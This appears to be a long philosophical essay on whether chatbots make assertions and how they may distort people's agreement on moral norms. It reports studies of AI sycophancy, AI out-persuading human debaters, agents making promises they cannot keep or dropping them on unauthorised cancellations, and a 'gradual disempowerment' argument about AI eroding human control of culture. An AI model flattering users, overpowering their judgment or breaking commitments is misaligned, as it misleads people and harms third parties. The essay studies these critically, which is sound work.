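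Williams and Bayne take a middle position and classify current chatbots as "proto-asserters", along with toddlers. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted anything, because she has a shaky grasp of the words, of what her parents know and of the norms that speakers observe. Part of Williams and Bayne's evidence about chatbots comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A thermometer has no such patterns, and it can't explain its readings or switch to telling a story.

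The category describes chatbots fairly, but it settles little about standing, because a toddler and a chatbot fall short in different ways. Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for young children in any robust sense. But a child loses something that matters to her if her parents no longer believe her when she says that her brother hit her. A chatbot can defend its claims much better than she can, but it may lose nothing if nobody believes it.

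Other philosophers think that chatbots don't assert even in part. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that people who talk with a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe in which its literally meaningless output counts as speech. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that chatbots' utterances are simulations of assertion, because statistical regularities produce them and the chatbots take on no commitments.

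*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) argues on ethical grounds that language models can't assert, because they aren't cooperative speakers. A cooperative speaker shows a kind of respect for the person she is talking to by caring about getting things right for that person. In a joint activity, anyone who receives such respect ought to return it, since otherwise he is taking advantage of the other person. But nobody owes a language model this respect, so models don't have it for us. The argument works only if we are surer that we owe models nothing than that they take no proper account of our purposes. Almotahari defines this respect as a disposition to weigh a partner's conversational goal in deliberation and act accordingly, and developers train chatbots to do something that looks much like it. Someone who thinks that a chatbot deliberates could use the same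 reasoning to conclude that we do owe it some respect.

### Moral verdicts

This debate is mostly about factual claims. Moral verdicts raise a further difficulty, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) help to identify in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* by sorting utterances by function. "It's raining" represents how things are, "Seek out therapy immediately" directs the hearer to do something, and "I'm so angry right now" expresses a state of the speaker. They are wary of AI systems making expressive utterances, because these seem to presuppose a speaker who has that state. They allow exceptions in some contexts and take no position on whether a machine could have a mind.

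On Gibbard's theory, "Your resentment is unwarranted" both expresses the speaker's state of mind and directs the hearer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a directive is good if it serves a goal the hearer has reason to pursue. By that standard, a chatbot could give a man excellent advice about his resentment without having any state of mind. But if the chatbot accepts no norm, the man has no one to disagree with and can only decide whether the advice is useful.

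Their caution applies most clearly to feelings. Accepting a norm isn't a feeling, and the steadiness of chatbots' moral verdicts is at least some evidence of a state that the verdicts could express. But a chatbot that writes "I'd be furious too" claims more than that it accepts a norm. When a friend says this to someone who is angry, she gives him some evidence that his anger makes sense, because she has been angry herself and has learned from other people which of her own outbursts were silly. A chatbot doesn't have that experience, but its words may encourage him just as much.

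### Forgetting and remembering

Many chatbots start each conversation with no record of earlier ones. A user who remembers getting bad advice can trust the chatbot less, but he can't make it answer for that advice. If he pastes in the old conversation, it will probably apologize, though it might also apologize for something he had made up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise the same worry about promises. A chatbot may promise to help if your bicycle breaks down, but it can't keep its word if it has no memory of the promise and no means of helping.

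Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often AI agents promise to act later when nothing in their tools or software can carry out the promise. They tested models on 293 requests for some kind of follow-up. When the models had no suitable tool and nobody had told them so, four smaller models made such promises in 45.9 percent of responses. The rate for a frontier model was only 4.4 percent, mostly because it deferred or asked a question instead of promising. People would soon stop relying on a person who often promised things she had no means of doing.

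Lasting memory removes part of the difficulty. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, put six models in a simulated workplace chat. Alice, for example, asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Somebody later cancels the request. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the employer's policy authorizes can release the assistant from its promise, regardless of seniority. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically acknowledged Alice's own cancellation but carried out the task anyway in 69 percent of runs. Two other models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, almost never did this. But when the employer had no stated policy, they dropped the promise after a colleague's direct cancellation in 89 and 83 percent of runs, respectively, mostly without asking Alice.

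Wei and colleagues had five models keep a written ledger of their commitments, and four of them stopped acting on promises from which Alice or her delegate had released them. For gpt-6-luna, a paragraph explaining who may release a promise produced correct behavior in 49 percent of cases, and adding the ledger raised this to 83 percent. So engineers can give an assistant a record of what it has said and a rule about whom it owes. Alice can then point to the promise and usually get what was promised. If the assistant fails her anyway, she can complain, but it isn't clear that the assistant loses anything as a result.

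*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes a different kind of answerability, in which automated systems back their assertions with a warrant that people can challenge. For a factual claim, the warrant might be a source that the user can check. For a moral verdict, it would have to consist largely of reasons, which chatbots produce easily. The man could then show that the reasons are bad, which would be worth doing for his own sake. But an adviser who has to defend her reasons to friends has a motive to think them through beforehand, and the proposal doesn't give a chatbot that motive.

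### Speaking for a user

Someone other than the model might bear the consequences of a bad assertion. The philosopher Philip Nickel imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She does the talking, but he makes the request and is responsible for it. Several philosophers treat machines as such proxies for people or companies.

This idea works best for an agent that bargains on a particular user's behalf. Suppose a tenant's agent writes to her landlord that a 12 percent rent rise would be unfair after two winters with a broken boiler. The landlord knows whom the agent represents and can take his objections to the tenant. But she may have told the agent only to get the rent down, and the agent may have come up with the fairness argument itself. Williams and Bayne, following Butlin and Viebahn, describe the dilemma this creates. A proxy who reads out a script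 only passes on someone else's assertion, while one who is free to interpret makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks. The second proxy therefore needs whatever an ordinary asserter needs, and people can blame her for getting the principal wrong.

The tenant can settle the matter by reading the letter and either endorsing or disowning it. Until she does, the landlord can't tell whether it is a complaint about his conduct or a bargaining tactic. If he has promised her a new boiler and the agent offers to release him from the promise in return for a higher rent, he should check that she has authorized the offer, for the same reason that the office assistant should check with Alice.

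In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted, which could easily happen to the tenant. As Williams and Bayne point out, the problem is worse in an ordinary chat, because no human wrote or approved the particular sentence and it has no obvious principal behind it. The most plausible candidate is the company that made the chatbot.

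### Speaking for a company

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have and which it uses in training. The document compares Claude's position with that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people with very different convictions. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political and moral questions. If a user asks for its view, it may acknowledge having one but decline to share it. This reticence is mainly for questions such as the ethics of abortion, on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic also tells Claude not to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. Its honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions but not to persuasive essays or roles that a user has requested, so Anthropic writes as if Claude can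 assert things.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default, to describe the significant positions on a disputed question fairly, and never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. OpenAI admits that the assistant may therefore stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong, and justifies this by saying that an assistant exists to help humanity, not to shape it.

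A chatbot that stays neutral by setting out both sides of a question doesn't demand that users accept either norm, but it makes another conversational demand by implying that reasonable people may accept either. That is itself a judgment about which norms people must share, and many campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate reject it. The company makes this judgment when it decides which questions count as contested. Reticence about divisive public issues also doesn't affect most everyday moral talk, such as whether a man should be honest with his sister.

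Anthropic's constitution describes the company as ultimately responsible for Claude, and businesses that build products on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use in those products. But being responsible for a product is different from asserting what it says. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But if Alexa agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't, Amazon can truthfully reply that the device isn't defective and is still learning. Nobody at Amazon controlled the mistake or could have predicted it. Yet someone seems to owe the owner an answer, because a promise creates an obligation to the person who receives it. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either say that chatbots don't really speak or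 broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and he finds the second option more attractive.

This argument is persuasive for single sentences, but less so for norms that a chatbot states regularly. Since models' moral verdicts are fairly steady, a developer can often predict what its chatbot will say about a familiar kind of case, and can train it to answer differently. Unlike Löhr's Alexa, most chatbots also don't retrain themselves on each user's complaints. If Claude regularly advises people to be frank with their siblings, it is fair to ask Anthropic to defend the tendency, much as we might ask a newspaper to defend its advice column. But the company might reply that it has no opinion about siblings and that users found the advice helpful. The man would then know who is responsible for the advice, but he still wouldn't have found anyone who holds the norm.

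### Correction by the company

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within twenty-four hours because it was posting obscene and inflammatory messages. In November 2022 Meta took down the public version of Galactica, a model for answering scientific questions, three days after launch, because users could prompt it to give incorrect, racist or sexist answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss both cases as failures to respect the norms of a particular kind of conversation. Neighbours may shun a man who posts slurs, and he has to go on living among them. Nobody could shun Tay after Microsoft removed it. Microsoft bore the embarrassment and was the only party that could respond to the critics.

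Retraining is less drastic. Suppose many users complain that a chatbot is too quick to advise people to cut off their families, and its developer retrains it until it stops. The complaints have changed which norms the chatbot states. But when Priya criticized Tom over the landlord, he could answer her, and she might have found that he had a point. Retraining gives the chatbot no chance to answer, and it would have changed the chatbot's advice just as effectively if the complaints had been foolish. So retraining repairs the chatbot, much as recalibration repairs the thermometer. The discussion takes place between the users and the developer, who can argue back or refuse to retrain it.

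Monti reaches a related conclusion in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A chatbot adapts to what its users write, but it doesn't reflect on norms and reorient its own conduct the way Habermas expects of people who reason together. It therefore influences its users' deliberation without the reciprocity that discussion requires. Monti thinks more explainable systems would only partly remove the concern.

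Parents also correct toddlers without inviting a reply, but the child will soon be able to argue back. A developer's correction would be more like a parent's if the model could contest it. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic commits to explaining its reasoning to Claude rather than just dictating, and to developing ways for Claude to register disagreement. These commitments bring correction closer to discussion, but Anthropic still decides how much weight a disagreement deserves, and it can train the next model not to share it.

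### Living with the terms

Gibbard's speakers have to live under the norms they agree on. A forager who claims 6 units of honey where most people claim 5 usually goes home with nothing, and he soon learns that the norm he favours doesn't work there. An adviser who tells every forager to claim 6 doesn't go hungry when the advice fails, so he can't learn from it in the same way. He also takes no risk that would give his hearers evidence that he believes what he says.

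A speaker can't need a personal stake in every question, though. According to Gibbard, whom Morris quotes, people work out by talking "how to feel about things in our lives, and in the lives of others". A childless woman can object to the way her neighbours treat their son. But she has lived under norms about cruelty herself, and people on her street will let her know if she is a hypocrite or a busybody. Her stake is that she has to go on living among people who judge her.

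It is unclear whether a chatbot could have a stake of any kind. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it published an assessment of their welfare. Daily Nous (2025) noted that Eleos AI, which Butlin runs with the philosopher Rob Long, did part of the work. The assessment found that Claude shows consistent behavioral preferences. These are a reasonable place to start looking for interests, though a system could have consistent preferences without anything being good or bad for it. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of the models it has released and to interviewing models about their preferences when it retires them. These measures will matter to Claude only if it has interests, which nobody has established.

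Even if retirement or retraining were bad for a chatbot, that would give it a reason to please the people whose ratings and complaints decide its future, not everyone its advice affects. The company also has a commercial interest in pleasing those people. The man's sister isn't one of them. If he takes the chatbot's advice and tells her in detail why he has been angry for ten years, she has to live with the result but has no conversation to rate. If a friend of the family had given him the same advice, she could have taken it up with the friend.

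## How AI speakers can distort agreement on norms

Gibbard's account of coordination assumes that the people who discuss a norm are mostly the people who will live under it. If the norm hurts one of them, she can object, and the others have to answer her or give way. The man's sister never talked to the chatbot, so she could not object in that conversation. AI speakers distort agreement on norms when people still work out what to do and how to feel by talking, but their conclusions no longer reflect this mutual adjustment among the people affected.

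### Influence, error and distortion

Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara have to look after their elderly father. Ben proposes that whoever lives nearest should do most of the work. Anna lives nearest and says she would have to give up her job. After a few evenings of discussion, they agree that she will visit and that Ben and Cara will pay for a cleaner. Ben is more persuasive than his sisters and gets more of what he wants than they do. This is still ordinary influence, because Anna's objection changed the arrangement and Ben has to keep paying his share of the cleaner's wages.

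The three of them might also make a mistake together. If they decide that hiring a nurse would be shameful, they may exhaust themselves for years. But they arrived at the norm through their own discussion, and their exhaustion gives each of them a reason to reconsider it.

Suppose that Ben takes each of Anna's objections to a chatbot, which tells him that he has done plenty and writes him a reply. Anna is then arguing with a system that won't visit her father or worry about him. If she gives in, the siblings will have reached a norm by talking, but it will reflect what the chatbot wrote more than what the three of them can manage. This could happen even if the chatbot's proposal was fair. The trouble would then appear later, when Cara loses her job and they have to renegotiate a rule that none of them worked out.

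To show that AI speakers distort agreement on norms, researchers would need evidence that these speakers change people's judgments and that the people affected can do little to push back. Experiments so far have mostly tested whether judgments change.

### One-sided persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, typically chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

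The researchers recruited increasingly skilled human opponents, starting with ordinary online workers and then the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also hired 19 professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

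| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the non-political chat | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

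The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

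Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, which leaves a hearer no time to answer each one or check whether any two are consistent. A hearer who stops objecting may only have run out of time. Biologists who treat moral signals as manipulation expect hearers to learn a speaker's tricks and resist them, but that also takes time.

However, the human persuaders in the experiments also argued for positions that the researchers had chosen or the debaters had voted for, and no reply from a participant would have made them stop. So the results show that AI systems are stronger advocates than people, but not that their advocacy is more one-sided than a canvasser's. Outside the experiments, a canvasser who repeatedly hears the same good objection may begin to doubt his cause, and he can resign, whereas an AI system that a campaign has instructed to argue for the cause will do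 so just as well in the next conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the comparison group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the AI also influenced what people did, at least when little was at stake.

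Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this ability could help small charities compete with richer rivals. But even if both sides of a policy dispute had equally good systems, the companies that supply them would gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and those companies needn't live under the resulting policies.

### Advice on right and wrong

People also ask chatbots what is right when no one has instructed the chatbot to persuade them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times in different words, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers, followed by one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one,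 a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, he can save the five by pushing a stranger off a bridge.

Participants' verdicts moved toward whichever answer they had read, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority's view. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Eighty percent of participants said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice, but the verdicts participants claimed they would have given followed the advice nearly as closely as their actual ones.

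The experiment has serious limits. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, or about 32 in each of the 24 conditions. Because everyone received advice, the experiment couldn't show how far either answer moved people from their initial views.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the test in Japan and compared the results with those of 111 people who received no advice. Without advice, about half approved of switching the trolley and 22.5 percent approved of pushing the stranger. Advice from ChatGPT or an expert shifted verdicts on the switch but had no detectable effect on the bridge case, where Krügel and colleagues had seen a majority change sides. Ikeda suggests that judgments rooted in strong negative feelings are harder to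 move. Gibbard could accept this, because he thinks talk influences feelings without fully controlling them.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested advice on everyday choices between helping oneself and helping others, rather than on trolley problems, which few people ask chatbots about. In the first study, participants trusted a human philosopher more than an AI system, but the same advice persuaded them equally whichever source the researchers named. In the second, participants first used a real chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or irrelevant advice. The quality of that advice had no detectable effect on how persuasive the chatbot's next piece of advice was. In the third, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with none, though patently absurd reasons seemed to make a recommendation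 less persuasive.

These results help identify which of Gibbard's kinds of influence the chatbot had. If Priya trusts her aunt because the aunt has kept the same friends for forty years, she would trust her less if the friends left. Participants in the second study didn't adjust their trust this way, so they weren't relying on the chatbot's record. If good reasons added nothing, the chatbot probably wasn't changing minds through Socratic influence either, although a bare recommendation can prompt someone to think of reasons for it. Landes and colleagues think people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

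### Flattery

Chatbots can also weaken the demands that other people make. When Priya reminded Tom that he had used his little brother to deceive the landlord, he had to defend himself or back down. If he takes the story to a chatbot that says he was under a lot of pressure, he may never do either. Blackburn thinks people tend to lose a resentment that nobody else would share. A chatbot that endorses every resentment removes that reason to let one go.

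AI models tend to agree with and flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On everyday requests for advice, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do about 48 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. Reddit users aren't a moral authority, and the forum sided with none of the posters because the researchers selected the posts that way. Still, the models often supported people whose peers would have made them justify themselves.

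They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the people in the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the differences between people who received flattering replies and those who received critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

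| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to apologize or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, replies in different styles | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, replies labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined quarrel. About 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after a flattering one. Flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may explain the difference.

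It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to flattery, because the live chat experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a condemning one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report, in a preprint covering two of the three experiments, that they instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. A real friend's response would probably fall somewhere between those of the two chatbots.

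In the honey game, flattery can harm people who never receive it. Suppose everyone claims and gets five of the ten units. Then an adviser convinces one person in ten that he deserves six because he worked so hard. When he meets another forager, their claims add up to more than ten, and both get nothing. Only meetings between two people who claim five succeed. These make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of meetings, so the average falls from 5 units to 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, a loss of nearly a fifth. The people who claim six get nothing and should soon learn to ask for less, unless the adviser keeps telling them that the other forager was unreasonable.

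Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so they may be rewarding flattery without intending to. But in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it flattered them too much.

### One adviser for millions

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites a figure of about a billion ChatGPT messages a day and suggests that any moral leaning in the model could therefore affect a whole society's morality. Sharing an adviser can help people coordinate. If everyone in Oberlin had asked the same chatbot who should ring back after a dropped call, the town would have settled on a rule at once. But uniform advice causes trouble when the best rule depends on people's circumstances. Telling adults to put their own needs before their parents'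 may be sensible in a country with good pensions, but harmful in a village where old people live on what their sons give them.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review the evidence that language models make people's writing and thinking more alike. They argue that a system trained to predict the next word favours common phrasings, which users then absorb and repeat. Because the training text over-represents wealthy, English-speaking societies, they don't expect opinion to drift toward a neutral middle. In one experiment they describe, Indians who wrote about topics such as food with a model's help produced essays closer to those of Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols. In another, researchers built writing assistants that favoured one side of a question about social media.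 People who wrote with these assistants took that side in their text, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

Shared assistants may also lead people to take fewer positions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a user study in which people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model produced 68.9 percent more essays that took no side than those who had no model. The test behind this figure involved only about 70 essays, which another model sorted. The writers may still have had opinions, but a neutral essay gives readers no position to accept or answer, so a discussion made up of such essays would give people little to adjust to.

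Agreement also becomes weaker evidence when it comes from one source. If three friends disagree with Priya but all of them asked the same chatbot, they count as one dissenter, just as they would if they had only repeated her aunt's opinion. She usually can't tell where their views came from, so she may give up a view she should have kept. She can't easily solve this by asking another company's chatbot, since models from American and Chinese companies made almost identical choices when researchers gave them the same requests for advice.

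Much of this literature supports weaker conclusions than its titles suggest. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most earlier studies compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which is weak evidence about people who use AI for help. Some of the newest work uses models of society. In the simulated discussions of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model told to stay neutral pulled like-minded groups back from extreme views, which many people would welcome, and a model had the most influence when it tailored its contributions to each person. The formal model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) identifies conditions under which personalized assistants would keep people's writing diverse. Personalization might therefore reduce uniformity, but it might also make each assistant more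 influential and more likely to flatter.

### Single verdicts and lasting norms

A norm that someone accepts should influence them on many occasions, but most of these experiments measured one verdict a few minutes after the conversation.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. If the conversations had established a norm of generosity, they should have affected this donation.

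Some effects last longer. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking to ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. But a conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, and someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false can keep using that knowledge. A good argument for a norm may have a less lasting effect, because the person who hears it returns to neighbours whose unchanged expectations may draw him back to the old norm.

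A brief change of mind can have permanent results. The participants in the flattery experiments were less willing to apologize, and an apology can come too late. If Tom decides over a weekend that he did nothing wrong and doesn't change his mind until March, Priya may have moved out by then.

The evidence is thinnest on the main subject of Gibbard's theory, whether people's norms and feelings mesh with one another's. The persuasion, advice and flattery experiments recruited strangers one at a time. None followed a family, an office or a village to see whether its members came to resent different things or could no longer settle their quarrels. Sourati and colleagues say that the field lacks studies following users over time. Researchers could give some shared households a flattering chatbot, others a critical one and others none, then ask the members a year later which complaints about the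 washing-up are fair and measure how far they agree.

### When culture no longer depends on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by hostile machines. As AI systems replace people in one role after another, the economy, governments and culture would gradually stop responding to human needs, and Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in an existential catastrophe. Applied to norms, the argument runs roughly like this:

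1. Until now, a norm has survived only if people learned it, repeated it and enforced it.
2. This dependence kept norms within limits, because people who suffered under a norm could argue, refuse or leave.
3. AI systems are taking over part of the work of stating norms, applying them and passing them on.
4. Companies and campaigns that use AI for this work gain an advantage over those that don't, so the change continues without anyone deciding on it as a whole.
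5. Whether a norm spreads will therefore depend less on whether people can live with it.
6. People will find it hard to notice and correct the drift, because they will judge the new norms by standards that came from the same systems.

The claim that norms stayed within limits because they depended on people is only partly true. As gene-culture theorists point out, punishment can sustain norms that leave everybody worse off. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years because no family wanted to be the first to stop and find that its daughter couldn't marry. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that footbinding was a convention, and that it collapsed quickly once reformers persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Dependence on people didn't prevent the norm, but it meant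 that the families who suffered from it could end it by agreeing to.

AI systems already do some of the talking that people used to do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that AI systems write a growing share of social media posts, that political campaigns use them to hold text conversations with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. But people still decide which of the systems' statements to act on and do nearly all the enforcing of norms. If Ben's sisters think he is shirking, they will tell him so, whatever the chatbot has told him.

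Flattery illustrates the competitive pressure in the argument, because users prefer flattering chatbots, and these chatbots make them less willing to apologize. Developers can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update. They also have commercial reasons to keep their products responsive to people, though mainly to their users.

The last step raises a difficulty for Gibbard, who argues that people must give some weight to the judgment of those who shaped how they think. If a girl learned many of her norms from a chatbot, the same argument seems to give her reason to trust chatbots. She could reply that the chatbot only passed on what millions of human writers had thought, but that reply would weaken as more training text comes from earlier models.

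*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as AI advances, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI would keep advancing without interruption. The criticism is fair, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations, investors and legal protection, and a society whose institutions were failing its members might not keep supplying these smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that institutions can serve people badly for a long time while remaining good at building things. The argument about norms requires even less AI progress, since existing chatbots already give moral advice on a very large scale.

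### Preachers, printers and broadcasters

One-sided moral talk is older than AI. Medieval preachers addressed silent congregations, pamphlet readers couldn't get answers to their questions, and millions of radio listeners could respond only by switching off. People adopted norms from all three, and societies kept arguing about how to live. Anyone who thinks chatbots are different from these earlier forms of one-way communication has to explain how.

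People may also discount what machines tell them, but this distrust doesn't protect them much from being influenced. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarizes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, trust depends partly on whether people are comfortable with an AI system's moral reasoning, and they are especially wary when it is utilitarian. Participants in the 12-country study still moved their judgments toward the AI's advice. In the flattery experiments, people rated a reply lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI system, but it affected their judgment just as much.

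A stronger reason for calm is that AI persuasion has limited reach. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a long conversation about policy, and they note that how many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Even a very persuasive AI won't change norms if everyone ignores it. This is less reassuring about personal advice, because people seek it out, often soon after a quarrel, when their view of what happened is least settled.

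Older media also let people adjust to one another afterwards. A congregation heard the same sermon, could dispute it on the way home, and could see whether the preacher kept his own rules. Luther's opponents printed replies to his pamphlets. In 1955 the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that broadcasts influenced many people indirectly, through acquaintances who followed the news and discussed it with them. A chatbot may give thousands of people similar advice, but each receives it alone, in a conversation that refers to their own life. When Ben returns to the discussion about their father with a new argument, Anna can dispute what he tells her, but she can't read or correct what he told the chatbot about her.

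## AI systems as mediators and as groups that form conventions

Anna would have less reason to worry about Ben's chatbot if she, Ben and Cara all wrote to one system, and it drafted a text for the three of them to accept or reject. A team mostly from Google DeepMind has built such a system and named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In separate experiments, populations of AI models settled on a shared convention with no people involved.

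### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on small groups, typically of five British adults, who never spoke to each other. A group might consider whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Each question took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

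1. Each member privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model, which the researchers had trained on statements that earlier groups rated highly, writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by the opinion that member wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and puts forward the winner. It repeats the drafting and voting to give the members several statements to choose from.
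5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each privately criticizes the one that comes top.
6. The system drafts and votes again, taking the criticisms into account, and the members rank the revised statements.

Suppose the system has three drafts for the siblings. In the first, whoever lives nearest does most of the work. In the second, Anna visits while Ben and Cara pay for a cleaner. In the third, all three pay for a nurse. The system predicts that Ben would rank them in that order, that Anna would put the cleaner first and the nurse second, and that Cara would put the nurse first and the cleaner second. Each draft gets one first place, but Anna and Cara prefer the cleaner to relying on the nearest sibling, and Anna and Ben prefer the cleaner to the nurse, so the cleaner beats each alternative by two votes to one. The researchers used the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks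 the draft that beats every other one-to-one, if there is one. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. In a follow-up to the experiments, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the simulated election more than any other part of the system for the statements' popularity.

### What happened to people's opinions

The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's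 statements clearer and more informative, though no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine had a respectable lead over amateurs, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with professional mediators, who would also talk to the parties more than once.

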